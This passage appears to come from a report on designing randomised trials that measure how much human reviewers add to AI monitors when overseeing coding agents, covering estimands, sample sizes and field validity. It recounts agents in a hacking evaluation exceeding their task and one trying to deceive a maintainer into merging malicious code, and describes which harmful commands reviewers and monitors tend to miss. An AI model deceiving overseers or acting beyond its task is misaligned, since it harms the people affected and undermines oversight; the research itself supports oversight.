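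The closest precedent for such a study is the uplift trial, which randomly gives some participants access to AI to see how much it helps them. An oversight study instead measures how much a person improves an AI system's results. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift trials. The 16 trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and all but one were randomised. Only one of the experts worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about trials that companies run internally.

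### The quantity to estimate

The company needs to know the change in uncaught harm when this reviewer joins this agent and this monitor. For one kind of bad action, the harm that the reviewer prevents is

N × p × s × (1 − M) × R

where N is the number of actions, p is the base rate, s is the average harm when a bad action gets through, M is the share of bad actions that the monitor stops, and R is the share of the remaining ones that the reviewer stops. If there are several kinds of bad action, researchers calculate this for each and add up the results.

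For example, suppose 1% of 100,000 actions are bad, and a monitor stops 89% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's did in its trial. Of the 1,000 bad actions, 110 get past the monitor, and a reviewer who stops 14% of those prevents about 15. If researchers tested the same reviewer without the monitor and the reviewer again stopped 14%, they would credit the reviewer with preventing 140 bad actions, although the monitor would have stopped most of them.

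The value of s depends on what the action damages. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real coding sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. These grades rank failures, but a leak may be thousands of times as costly as a deleted row, so the company would have to convert the grades into estimated losses.

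The formula and the example both assume that the reviewer cannot overrule the monitor. In Claude Code, the agent sometimes asks the user for permission after the monitor has blocked an action. If the reviewer approved 2% of the 890 bad actions that the monitor blocks, about 18 would get through, more than the 15 that the reviewer catches. A study of such a system would have to test these requests too.

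### Four arms

An arm is a group or condition that researchers compare with others. This study needs four.

| Arm | Needs participants? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | No | How much damage bad actions do when nothing stops them |
| Agent and monitor | No | The uncaught harm without a reviewer |
| Agent and reviewer | Yes | How well the reviewer does without a monitor |
| Agent, monitor and reviewer | Yes | The uncaught harm that remains with all safeguards |

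Comparing the second and fourth arms answers the company's question. The first arm is necessary because some bad actions do no damage. A command may fail, or the agent may notice its mistake and undo it. The reviewer should get no credit for preventing harm that would not have happened.

The third arm shows whether having a monitor makes the reviewer more or less careful. Suppose reviewers catch 25% of a set of failures without a monitor, but 14% of them when they know one is running. The company might then gain more by showing reviewers what the monitor misses than by hiring better reviewers. Anthropic's trial could not detect such an effect, because no tester worked with the monitor in place.

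Every arm has to use the same versions of the agent and the monitor. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a nominally unchanged model began refusing more requests while the team was still planning its experiment. Researchers can ask the developer to guarantee a fixed version, run all arms during the same weeks, and repeat a few standard tasks every week to detect unannounced changes. If a change affects all arms equally, the comparison remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions.

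### Choosing the failures

Seeded failures should come from real incidents, because invented ones are often too obvious. In the browser game described by scalex.dev, players missed about 12% of obviously destructive commands but a third of all threats. Anthropic has published several incidents that researchers could adapt. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a cluster of computers runs software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. In another, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control. That incident suits the billing example because the command looks routine, and the reviewer has to notice that it grants more access than the user requested.

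However, Anthropic's monitor stopped both of these actions, and the company wants to know what a reviewer adds when the monitor fails. Researchers therefore need to run a large pool of realistic failures through the monitor first. If it stops 89% of 300 failures, the other 33 matter for R. Participants in the arm without a monitor should also see some failures that the monitor would have stopped, as reviewers working without one would.

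Someone other than the monitor's developer should assemble the pool, since the developer could otherwise tune the monitor to the test cases and inflate M. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's monitor by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It kept one set of attacks hidden from Anthropic and used it to check whether improvements to the monitor carried over to new attacks.

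The study also needs many different failures, because some are far harder to catch than others, as Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed. If catch rates vary between failures with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over six failures has a standard error of about 12 points, no matter how many people take part. With 33 failures, it falls to about 5 points. Much of this uncertainty cancels out when comparing two arms that see the same failures, but it remains in any estimate of reviewers' catch rate for failures in general.

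### Acceptable actions and the base rate

The study also has to show participants enough acceptable actions to measure false alarms. In the browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% of all players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. About two in five of the players who caught every threat therefore blocked more than a fifth of the safe commands.

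Most acceptable actions are trivial, such as listing the files in a folder, and almost nobody would refuse them. A false alarm rate based on these actions would make any reviewer look precise. Researchers can add a similar but harmless action for each failure. For example, if the failure is a command that grants an administrative role when the user asked for a read-only one, the harmless version grants the read-only role. A reviewer who refuses only the administrative role has understood the difference, while one who refuses both may distrust anything that involves permissions.

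The base rate of failures should be as close as possible to the real one, because people miss more failures when they are rare. In the example, each participant reviews six coding tasks with about 100 actions each, and the researchers place six failures at random among the 600 actions, for a base rate of 1%. Some tasks contain no failure and others contain two, so participants cannot learn to expect one per task. At 45 seconds per action, reviewing takes 7.5 hours, which can be spread over six sessions.

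### Assigning participants

Anthropic's analysis of real sessions shows why random assignment matters. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of production-level severity or worse that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have done so because their work was riskier, in which case more harm would have occurred whichever safeguard they used. The sample also included only flagged sessions, so the figures do not measure how often harm occurs in each mode overall.

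Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits nobody measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines, recommends measuring participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them. With fewer than 500 participants, researchers should assign people in small balanced blocks within each level of expertise and experience, so that one arm does not get most of the experts by chance. Each participant should stay in one arm, because someone who has relied on a monitor may keep the same habits after researchers remove it.

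The main analysis should keep all participants in their assigned arms, a rule called intention to treat. Some developers will turn off approval prompts if they can, as many Claude Code users do. If the company allows this at work, the study should allow it too and count the failures those participants never saw as misses. Excluding these participants would measure only how well people review when they choose to.

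### What participants know

Participants will look for failures if they know that the researchers are counting the ones they miss. To avoid this, the researchers can describe the study as research on how developers work with coding agents, which is true but incomplete. Anthropic concealed the purpose of its trial in a similar way.

Participants should, however, know whether a monitor is running. Paskov and colleagues' experts said that it is often impossible to hide an AI system from the people who use it, so researchers must decide whether people's expectations distort the result or are part of normal use. In this study they are part of normal use, because the company's own reviewers will also know about the monitor.

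An ethics board has to approve the concealment in advance. After the last session, the researchers explain the seeded failures, tell participants which ones they missed, and let them withdraw their data. This debriefing is especially important in an oversight study, because participants may otherwise leave believing they approved something destructive, or never learn that they did. Anthropic's account of its trial mentions no such debriefing.

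Before the debriefing, researchers should ask whether participants suspected a test, but they should not exclude everyone who did. Catching a strange command gives participants good reason to be suspicious, so excluding them would remove many of the best reviewers and lower the catch rate. Researchers should instead report results with and without the suspicious participants. They should also report results for the first failure separately, since participants had not seen a failure before it.

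Participants may also warn each other about the failures or paste commands into another AI model for advice. Experts consulted by Paskov and colleagues suggested an "amnesty" period after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. As with exclusions for suspicion, researchers should report how much these exclusions change the result.

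### Pay and harmless execution

Participants' pay should resemble the rewards of the job. A developer earns a salary, gets credit for finished work, and rarely receives anything for refusing a command. The study can therefore pay a professional hourly rate, plus a bonus for completing coding tasks with working code. A bonus for every failure caught would produce a higher catch rate than the company could expect from its own staff. An appendix on uplift trials in the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends bonuses for reaching milestones and hourly pay that fits participants' skills, but warns that bonuses can tempt people to break the rules.

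No seeded failure should be able to do real damage, so the agent works on a copy of the billing software with invented customer data, and software intercepts each seeded command before it runs. In long tasks, approving a command also has to produce a believable result. If a participant approves deleting a folder and the folder is still there a minute later, they may guess that the command was seeded.

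The agent should continue to run normally after the participant refuses an action. If the participant refuses to grant the administrative role and then approves a script that grants it, the harm still occurs. Researchers should therefore count a failure as caught only if the harm has not happened by the end of the task.

### Preregistration and scoring

Preregistration means publishing the study plan with a time stamp before data collection starts. The plan states the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding data, the analysis, and the smallest effect that would matter to the company. Without preregistration, researchers can measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looks best. If they test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level and there is no real effect on any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

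When a study is registered matters because researchers who have seen early results can choose an analysis that suits them, even unintentionally. KIberblick reported that Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their study late. Outsiders cannot rule out that someone looked at the data first, though the late registration doesn't mean that anyone did. Anthropic's account of its trial of approval prompts mentions no preregistration.

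Researchers can score most decisions from the logs, since they know which actions were bad. Unclear cases need human judgment, such as when a participant edits the command, approves it after questioning the agent, or refuses it because of a typing error. Two people who don't know which arm the participant was in should score these cases separately. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a minimum agreement between scorers, for example an intraclass correlation above 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement.

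*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents do unnecessary defensive work, shows how to blind the people who rate agents' runs. Professional developers rated records of the runs without knowing which model produced each one, which condition it came from or how an automated judge had labelled it. The records were all in the same format and shown in random order. An oversight study would also have to remove the monitor's messages from the records, since these would reveal which arm the run came from.

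### How many participants

The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference the study should be able to detect. To compare two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, the number per arm is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

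Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 14%, roughly the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and 25%. If each person judges one failure, they need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.120 + 0.188) / 0.11² ≈ 200 people per arm.

A trial with 110 people in two equal arms, the median size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, would have only a 31% chance of detecting this difference. A careless reader might conclude from the likely null result that the monitor has no effect on reviewers.

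*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, because early studies in a young field tend to set the pattern for later ones. This raises the required sample to about 340 people per arm. The paper also notes that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. If the true rise were from 14% to 19.5%, half as large as planned, the study would need about 720 people per arm even at the 5% level.

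Asking each person to judge several failures reduces the number of people needed, but by less than one might expect, because one person's judgments resemble each other. A careful reviewer tends to catch most failures and a careless one to miss most. The correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of failures per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With six failures and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Two hundred people then supply 1,200 judgments, which are worth about 600 independent ones. That would be enough to detect a rise from 14% to about 20%, or to estimate a catch rate of 14% to within about 3 percentage points. For the original target of 25%, about 67 people per arm would do.

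If the correlation were 0.5, the same 1,200 judgments would provide only as much information as about 340 independent ones. Researchers therefore have to estimate the correlation in a pilot and report it afterwards. Showing each person more failures also has diminishing returns. With a correlation of 0.2, one person's judgments can never provide more information than five independent ones, even if that person reviews hundreds of failures.

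Testing whether the monitor affects subgroups differently, such as experienced developers and beginners, takes roughly four times the sample needed for the overall effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines*. A study with 200 people per arm can report such a difference only as a lead for later research.

### What a low base rate costs

When failures are rare, each participant is expensive because they must review many actions to encounter one. The table shows the review time per failure, at 45 seconds per action.

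| Base rate | Actions per failure | Reviewing time per failure | Total time for 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 minutes | 5 hours |
| 10% | 10 | 7.5 minutes | 25 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 75 minutes | 250 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12.5 hours | 2,500 hours |

At a 1% failure rate, each participant must review for a whole working day to encounter the six failures in the example. With 67 people in each of the two arms that need participants, the study requires about 1,000 hours of reviewing. At $100 an hour, their pay comes to about $100,000.

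Even then, the study reveals little about any individual reviewer. Someone who catches three of six failures could have a true catch rate anywhere between 12% and 88%. The company can learn how well its reviewers do on average, but not whom to promote or retrain.

A base rate of 1% is also too high to represent the work of a reviewer behind a monitor, where only about 0.11% of actions would be bad. Testing at that rate is impractical because a participant would have to review for more than 11 hours to see one bad action. Researchers can instead assign another group to sessions with a base rate of 10% and measure how much the catch rate falls between 10% and 1%. If it falls sharply, it probably falls further at 0.11%, and the company should treat the catch rate at 1% as an upper limit.

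### Description or statistical power

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory concluded in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. They asked ten employees without laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. All ten had internet access, and five also had ChatGPT. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days of work, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and a laboratory test confirmed the product for three with ChatGPT and two without.

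These numbers are compatible with no effect. If there were none, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one on the first attempt about half the time (p = 0.52). Romero-Severson and colleagues accept this and argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for such studies, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead record in detail what participants do at each step, including the number and kind of mistakes, and give observations of how participants use the AI as much weight as the counts.

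Their own observations from early trials support part of this argument. A version of ChatGPT that could see and hear told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Researchers can recognize this problem and start fixing it without a significance test, but a completion rate alone would not have revealed it.

Variation between people is usually a reason to recruit more of them, since a trial uses randomisation and larger numbers to separate an effect from individual differences. Adequate power was also feasible for the laboratory study. If the true completion rates were 60% and 20%, as observed on the first attempt, about 20 people per arm would give 80% power, although effects this large in small pilots often shrink in larger studies.

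Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for choosing a study's size. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, however, the chance of seeing even one success among 100 people is only 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

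Their argument is also weaker for studies of oversight. They assume that nobody will use an uplift study to make a yes-or-no decision, but the billing company has to decide whether to keep paying its reviewer. The outcome is also easier to measure, because a participant either stops the command or does not. The company could learn from a detailed description of ten reviewers how people come to approve a harmful command, but not whether reviewers stop 5% or 30% of such commands.

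The two positions partly overlap. The Los Alamos team also proposes large experiments, perhaps shared between several institutions, to find out where AI helps people and to build automated tests from the results. *Principles and Guidelines* demands statistical power but also asks researchers to collect interviews and screen recordings that explain the numbers.

Researchers studying reviewers can start with a pilot, watching and interviewing about ten people to learn whether the tasks are believable and the prompts readable. They would then finalize the design, register it and run the main trial with new participants. They should decide in advance when staff may help participants. At Los Alamos, experts helped volunteers who were stuck, so the completion rates partly reflect that help.

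The laboratory team's advice to divide a task into independent segments also applies here. A participant who fails one segment can still attempt the next, which shows researchers which segments are difficult. After the last session but before the debriefing, researchers could show participants the commands they missed and ask what each would do. A participant who now explains the danger correctly had probably not read the prompt, while one who still sees no problem lacks the knowledge to recognise it. These answers should not count towards the catch rate, because asking again is a hint.

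Even a well-designed trial covers only one agent, one group of people and one kind of work. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy decisions should rest on several studies with different designs, because changes that make a trial more realistic often make it harder to control. For example, reviewers who work in their usual office behave more naturally but are also more likely to discuss the strange commands with each other.

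### What a report must disclose

One expert complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' published accounts of uplift studies often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task. No reporting standard is specific to oversight studies. STREAM's 28 criteria cover automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Outsiders can use such a list to compare companies, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports on leading models. *Principles and Guidelines* covers trials with people, though nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

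*Principles and Guidelines* also provides a template for stating a result, with the population, condition, estimate, comparison and period. For the billing company, the result might read: "When professional developers approved this agent's changes to billing software over six sessions, they prevented an estimated 15 harmful actions per 100,000 (95% interval 12 to 18), compared with the monitor alone." The interval covers only the uncertainty in the reviewers' catch rate, and treats the base rate and the monitor's performance as known. A result that does not fit this template probably goes beyond what the study can support.

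To let outsiders judge the result, a report on a study of reviewer and agent should disclose at least the following:

- the versions of the agent, monitor and interface, the dates of the study, and any changes during it
- how the researchers recruited participants, what qualifications and experience with agents they had, what they earned, and what they knew about the purpose
- how many people the researchers assigned to each arm, how many finished, and whom they excluded and why
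- how many different failures they used, where these came from, who chose them, and what share the monitor stopped, with at least one complete example
- the base rate in the study and the best estimate of the base rate at work
- the time per action and the length of the sessions
- for each arm, the number of bad and acceptable actions that reviewers stopped and let through, and how these decisions overlapped with the monitor's
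- the uncertainty of each main result, the number of failures per person, and the correlation between one person's judgments
- when the researchers registered their plan relative to the first participant, and every departure from it
- who scored unclear cases, whether they knew the arm, and how often they agreed
- which ethics board approved the concealment, and how the debriefing worked
- who paid for the study, who could decide whether to publish it, and whether either sells the agent or the monitor
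- any serious disagreement within the team about what the results mean.

A company may have good reason to withhold some of this, since a published list of commands its monitor misses would help attackers. STREAM suggests showing sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that party's statement with the report.

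## Whether laboratory results hold at work

A company that reads the results of a well-run trial still has to judge whether its own reviewers would do as well as the participants. That depends on the trial's ecological validity, which is how closely its conditions match those at the company. Studies of reviewers usually differ from workplaces in seven ways, and these differences do not all bias the catch rate in the same direction.

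| In the study | At work | The study's catch rate is probably |
|---|---|---|
| The code is new to the participants | Reviewers often know the code | too low |
| Mistakes harm nobody | Mistakes can be expensive | too low |
| Participants know that someone is observing them | Nobody checks most decisions | too high |
| Failures are frequent | Failures are rare | too high |
| A session lasts an hour or two | Reviewing goes on for months | too high |
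| Paid testers review a practice project | Employees review their own project | too low, if testers know or care less |
| One person decides alone | Colleagues and later checks may catch what the reviewer misses | too low for the organisation, perhaps too high for the reviewer |

The first difference is shrinking, because agents now leave developers at work with the handicap that study participants always have, which is reviewing code they didn't write. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One compared reviewing someone else's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Another had only a "very surface level" understanding of code that an agent had written, and needed quite some time just to change a font size.

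The same developers checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that became part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Participants who work on invented software are in a situation closer to the demonstration.

People are probably more careful when they know they are being observed, but only about what they think the researchers are measuring. The testers in Anthropic's trial worked in an artificial setting and did not know that the approval prompts mattered, so any extra effort may have gone into their code.

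Colleagues and later checks are harder to account for. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 40% of failures, and a later check catches 30% of the rest. Together they catch 58%. If the reviewer relaxes because of the later check and catches only 25%, the total falls to 47.5%. If the reviewer caught less than about 14%, the total would fall below the 40% that the reviewer caught alone.

Because these biases oppose each other, a catch rate measured in the laboratory may be higher or lower than the rate at work. To measure the net effect, researchers have to give people the same cases in both settings. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, did this with 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They added the images to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and six of its radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory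 session.

The radiologists missed more of the cancers at work than in the laboratory (30% against 12%). They also raised fewer false alarms at work (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. The value of d′ was about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the laboratory, and c was about 0.2 at work and −0.3 in the laboratory. The radiologists had more reason to be careful at work, where they believed the patients were real, but the higher stakes did not make up for the other differences between the settings. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the rarity of cancer in ordinary screening, but the settings also differed in other ways.

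### Hunting for threats or doing a job

Some studies tell participants to look for threats, and others hide this purpose behind another task. The browser game described in scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* (August 2026) is an extreme case of the first kind. Players approved or refused a coding agent's commands for 60 seconds and were told they were "the last line of defense". Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed roughly a third of those. The exact miss rate is uncertain because the website derives it from a "mean accuracy" of 66.3%, which may include decisions about safe commands.

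Players chose to take part, many of them after seeing the game on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The same person could play repeatedly and learn the 37 threats. All of this probably raised the catch rate, as did the warning and the frequency of threats, while the time limit probably lowered it. Each run had only about ten decisions, so the game provides little evidence about fatigue. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end, but players may have been rushing as time ran out.

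Anthropic's testers, who were not told the purpose of their task, caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The instructions cannot explain the whole difference from the hunting task, because the commands, the people and the frequency of threats differed too. A hunting task measures whether people can recognise a threat when they look for one. A company that wants to predict its reviewers' performance needs a task with a hidden purpose, which measures whether people notice a threat while doing something else.

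The game's ranking of commands by how often players missed them is more likely to hold at work than its overall miss rate, because all players had the same warning and time pressure. Players most often missed a command that ran a script with a familiar name, approving it in 65% of cases. The script sent data to an outside server, and its contents were visible in the log just above the prompt. Players missed three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code.

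### Planting test items in real work

An organisation can avoid many of these differences by testing reviewers while they do their jobs. Airports do this by adding stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners know this happens, and when they report a suspicious item, the system immediately tells them whether it was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The planted images appeared on 2.9% of bags.

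To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners detect real items, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. Those who did better on the planted images also did better on the covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, possibly because some of the images look artificial. The planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for predicting how many real weapons they will find.

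A company could plant commands among an agent's real approval prompts in the same way, with software that intercepts them if the reviewer approves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking reviewers' catch rate on seeded faults over time. This would also provide enough data to assess individuals, which a short trial cannot do. In the airport data, about 100 planted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

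kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Four hundred images would therefore give about 0.9, the level recommended when a score has consequences for the person. If a reviewer sees 400 actions a day and 1% of them are planted, it takes 25 working days to collect 100 results and 100 working days to collect 400. These estimates depend on reviewers and failures varying about as much as screeners and X-ray images do.

Planting failures can change the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes failures more common. If a monitor leaves only 0.11% of actions harmful, planting another 1% makes harmful-looking actions about ten times as frequent. The reviewer will probably become more alert, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. Airports want this effect, and it may be a good reason for a company to keep planting after it has measured the catch rate. Reviewers may also come to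 regard every threat as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted. Covert tests with real items help prevent this.

How well staff do in a phishing exercise, in which their employer sends them fake fraudulent emails, depends heavily on the email. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten such emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1% to 30% across the emails. Similarly, a company that tested its reviewers with an obvious planted command in March and a subtle one in June could easily mistake the difference in difficulty for a decline in their performance.

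The exercise also tested training, which had helped people recognise phishing in most earlier laboratory studies. Employees of the healthcare organisation who clicked were sent to a training page, except for a randomly chosen control group. The training reduced the failure rate by only 2%. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which is less likely in a laboratory, where people have agreed to spend time on the study. Training for people who review agents could fail at work for the same reason.

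### The ethical costs of planting

Secret tests can distress the people who fail them. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, ran phishing exercises at a German university hospital and surveyed 530 employees who had fallen for an email. Sixty percent said they had been moderately to extremely scared, 41% felt shame and 36% felt guilt. The survey was voluntary, so the most upset employees may have been more likely to answer. Another hospital in the European Union stopped its exercise after staff protested and the union complained. Tolsdorf and colleagues add that European labour and privacy rules often prohibit tracking individual employees, which would rule out the personal scores that airports use.

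Evans and colleagues handled this better. Their 14 radiologists agreed in advance to take part but did not know which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. A company could likewise tell reviewers that it sometimes plants commands, explain each one soon afterwards, and keep the results out of decisions about pay. Reviewers may refuse too many commands for fear of missing a planted one, so the company would also have to measure false alarms. The airport study could not measure these because its records did not separate them from bags that broke other rules.

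### What logs and observation add

Logs of ordinary work cost less and deceive nobody, but they rarely contain the right answers. They can still set a limit on the catch rate. If reviewers refuse a share r of all actions and a share p is harmful, then even if every refusal is correct,

H ≤ r / p

Suppose experts carefully check a random sample of an agent's proposals and find that 5% are defective, while reviewers reject 2% of all proposals. The reviewers then catch at most 40% of the defective proposals, even if every rejection is correct. This limit is useful only if the rejection rate is lower than the defect rate. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, so if 1% of the proposed actions were defective, the calculation would put no limit on the share that users catch.

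Logs are more informative when later evidence shows which decisions were correct. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, sorted 2.9 million mammogram readings from Norway into correct and incorrect ones to see whether performance depended on an image's position in the batch. They could do this because later diagnoses reveal many missed cancers, but nothing comparable reveals most silent defects in software.

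Interviews and observation show whether a study tests something reviewers do, though they don't produce a catch rate. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents live. They gave agents small tasks and reviewed the results, often treating the agent's plan as evidence of what it had done. When an agent fixed a problem, the developers had to check the whole change again, because the fix might have altered something else. A study with one long live run and a single final decision would miss most of this. However, the interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

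### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. They argue that effective oversight has four components:

- *knowledge* of what the agent can do and where it tends to fail
- *observation* of its actions and intermediate steps
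- *control* over what it may do
- *intervention* in time to correct a failure.

They find that developers of agents mostly provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, although people can use these well only if they also have the other three.

People oversee agents by monitoring them in real time, auditing their results and steps afterward, and steering them, which means setting their limits and instructions before they start. Most experiments with reviewers leave out steering because the researchers configure the agent before the participant arrives. This can also make people look worse at oversight than they are. For example, a developer who forbids the agent to delete files prevents those deletions, but no refusal appears in the data.

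One of the laboratory's cases shows that a study can also have the wrong answer key. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the numbers passed the test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. A study that scored reviewers by the final numbers alone would count a scientist's rejection of this analysis as a false alarm.

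The lead researcher also had quick checks that an outsider would not know. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show one line rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, something is wrong. But this check misses some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

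The fieldwork covered a single laboratory, whose team was looking for agents' failures. Scientists who only want a result may check less. The fieldwork shows what good checking can involve, but not how often people do it.

### One contribution that a person refused

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case in which human review worked outside a study. In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking skills of several models, with internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and tried to deceive a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

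The refusal proves that a person can stop such an action even when the agent is trying to mislead them. It is almost no evidence of how often people would, because one catch in one attempt is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Maintainers of public projects also expect some strangers to send them bad code, whereas an employee has less reason to suspect a colleague's agent.

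The maintainer acted as a later check, of the kind most laboratory studies leave out, and was not responsible for overseeing the agent. The institute's staff learned of the activity through general security monitoring, about three days after it began. AISI warned that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

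The agent in this incident argued for its harmful action, whereas agents in many experiments usually propose one and wait for an answer. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of harmful actions when an agent pressures them than they do in studies with passive agents.

### When results expire

Even a realistic trial tests only one combination of agent, interface and workload. A week after Anthropic published its trial of approval prompts, those prompts stopped being the default on several plans. Changed conditions also caused the institute's incident. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable when testing earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

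Reviewers can catch a smaller share of failures than they did in an earlier test if the agent becomes more reliable or their workload grows. A better monitor also changes which failures reach them. When Anthropic improved its monitor after Apollo Research's tests, the new version caught about half of the hidden attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Suppose the old version missed 12 of 100 attacks. The new one would miss about 6 of those and about 2 others. A reviewer tested on the original 12 would not have seen those 2, which make up about a quarter of the attacks that now get through.

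A test can also become less informative over time, even if nothing else changes. The airport replaced at least 10% of its planted images each year, but screeners' scores still rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. As more scores approached perfect, the number of images needed to tell screeners apart with a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

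Researchers can still reuse much of a study when the agent changes, including the copy of the company's software, the harmless counterparts of each failure, the scoring rules and the analysis code. They can also reuse the seeded failures if they keep them secret, run them through the new monitor and check that the new agent could plausibly produce them. The biology laboratory builds its tasks to be rerun on different agents and versions. Its team worries that a task tuned to one detailed set of instructions may reveal little about how an agent performs for other scientists, so a reusable task should come with several versions of its instructions. Researchers can use estimates of how much reviewers and failures vary to plan the next study, but they have to measure the catch rate again.

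A repeat can be much smaller than the original if it only has to detect a large change. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%, with 80% power, takes about 94 independent judgments for each version of the agent. If each person judges six failures and the design effect is 2, each version needs about 32 people. Ideally, researchers test the old and new agents side by side. If the developer has withdrawn the old one, they can compare the new results with the stored ones, but some of the difference may then come from differences between the two groups of participants.

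## How study results should enter a deployment decision

Once a company has measured how well its reviewers do, it has to decide whether to let the agent run. For that it needs the residual risk, the expected harm that remains after all safeguards have acted:

residual risk = N × p × m × r × s

Here N is the number of actions, p is the base rate, m is the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses, r is the share of those misses that the reviewer also lets through, and s is the average harm from an action that gets past both.

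Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor that misses 11% of harmful actions lets through an average of 1.1 a day. The table shows how many remain after review by different reviewers, ignoring severity for now.

| Reviewer | Share of the monitor's misses caught | Harmful actions left per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.1 | about 400 |
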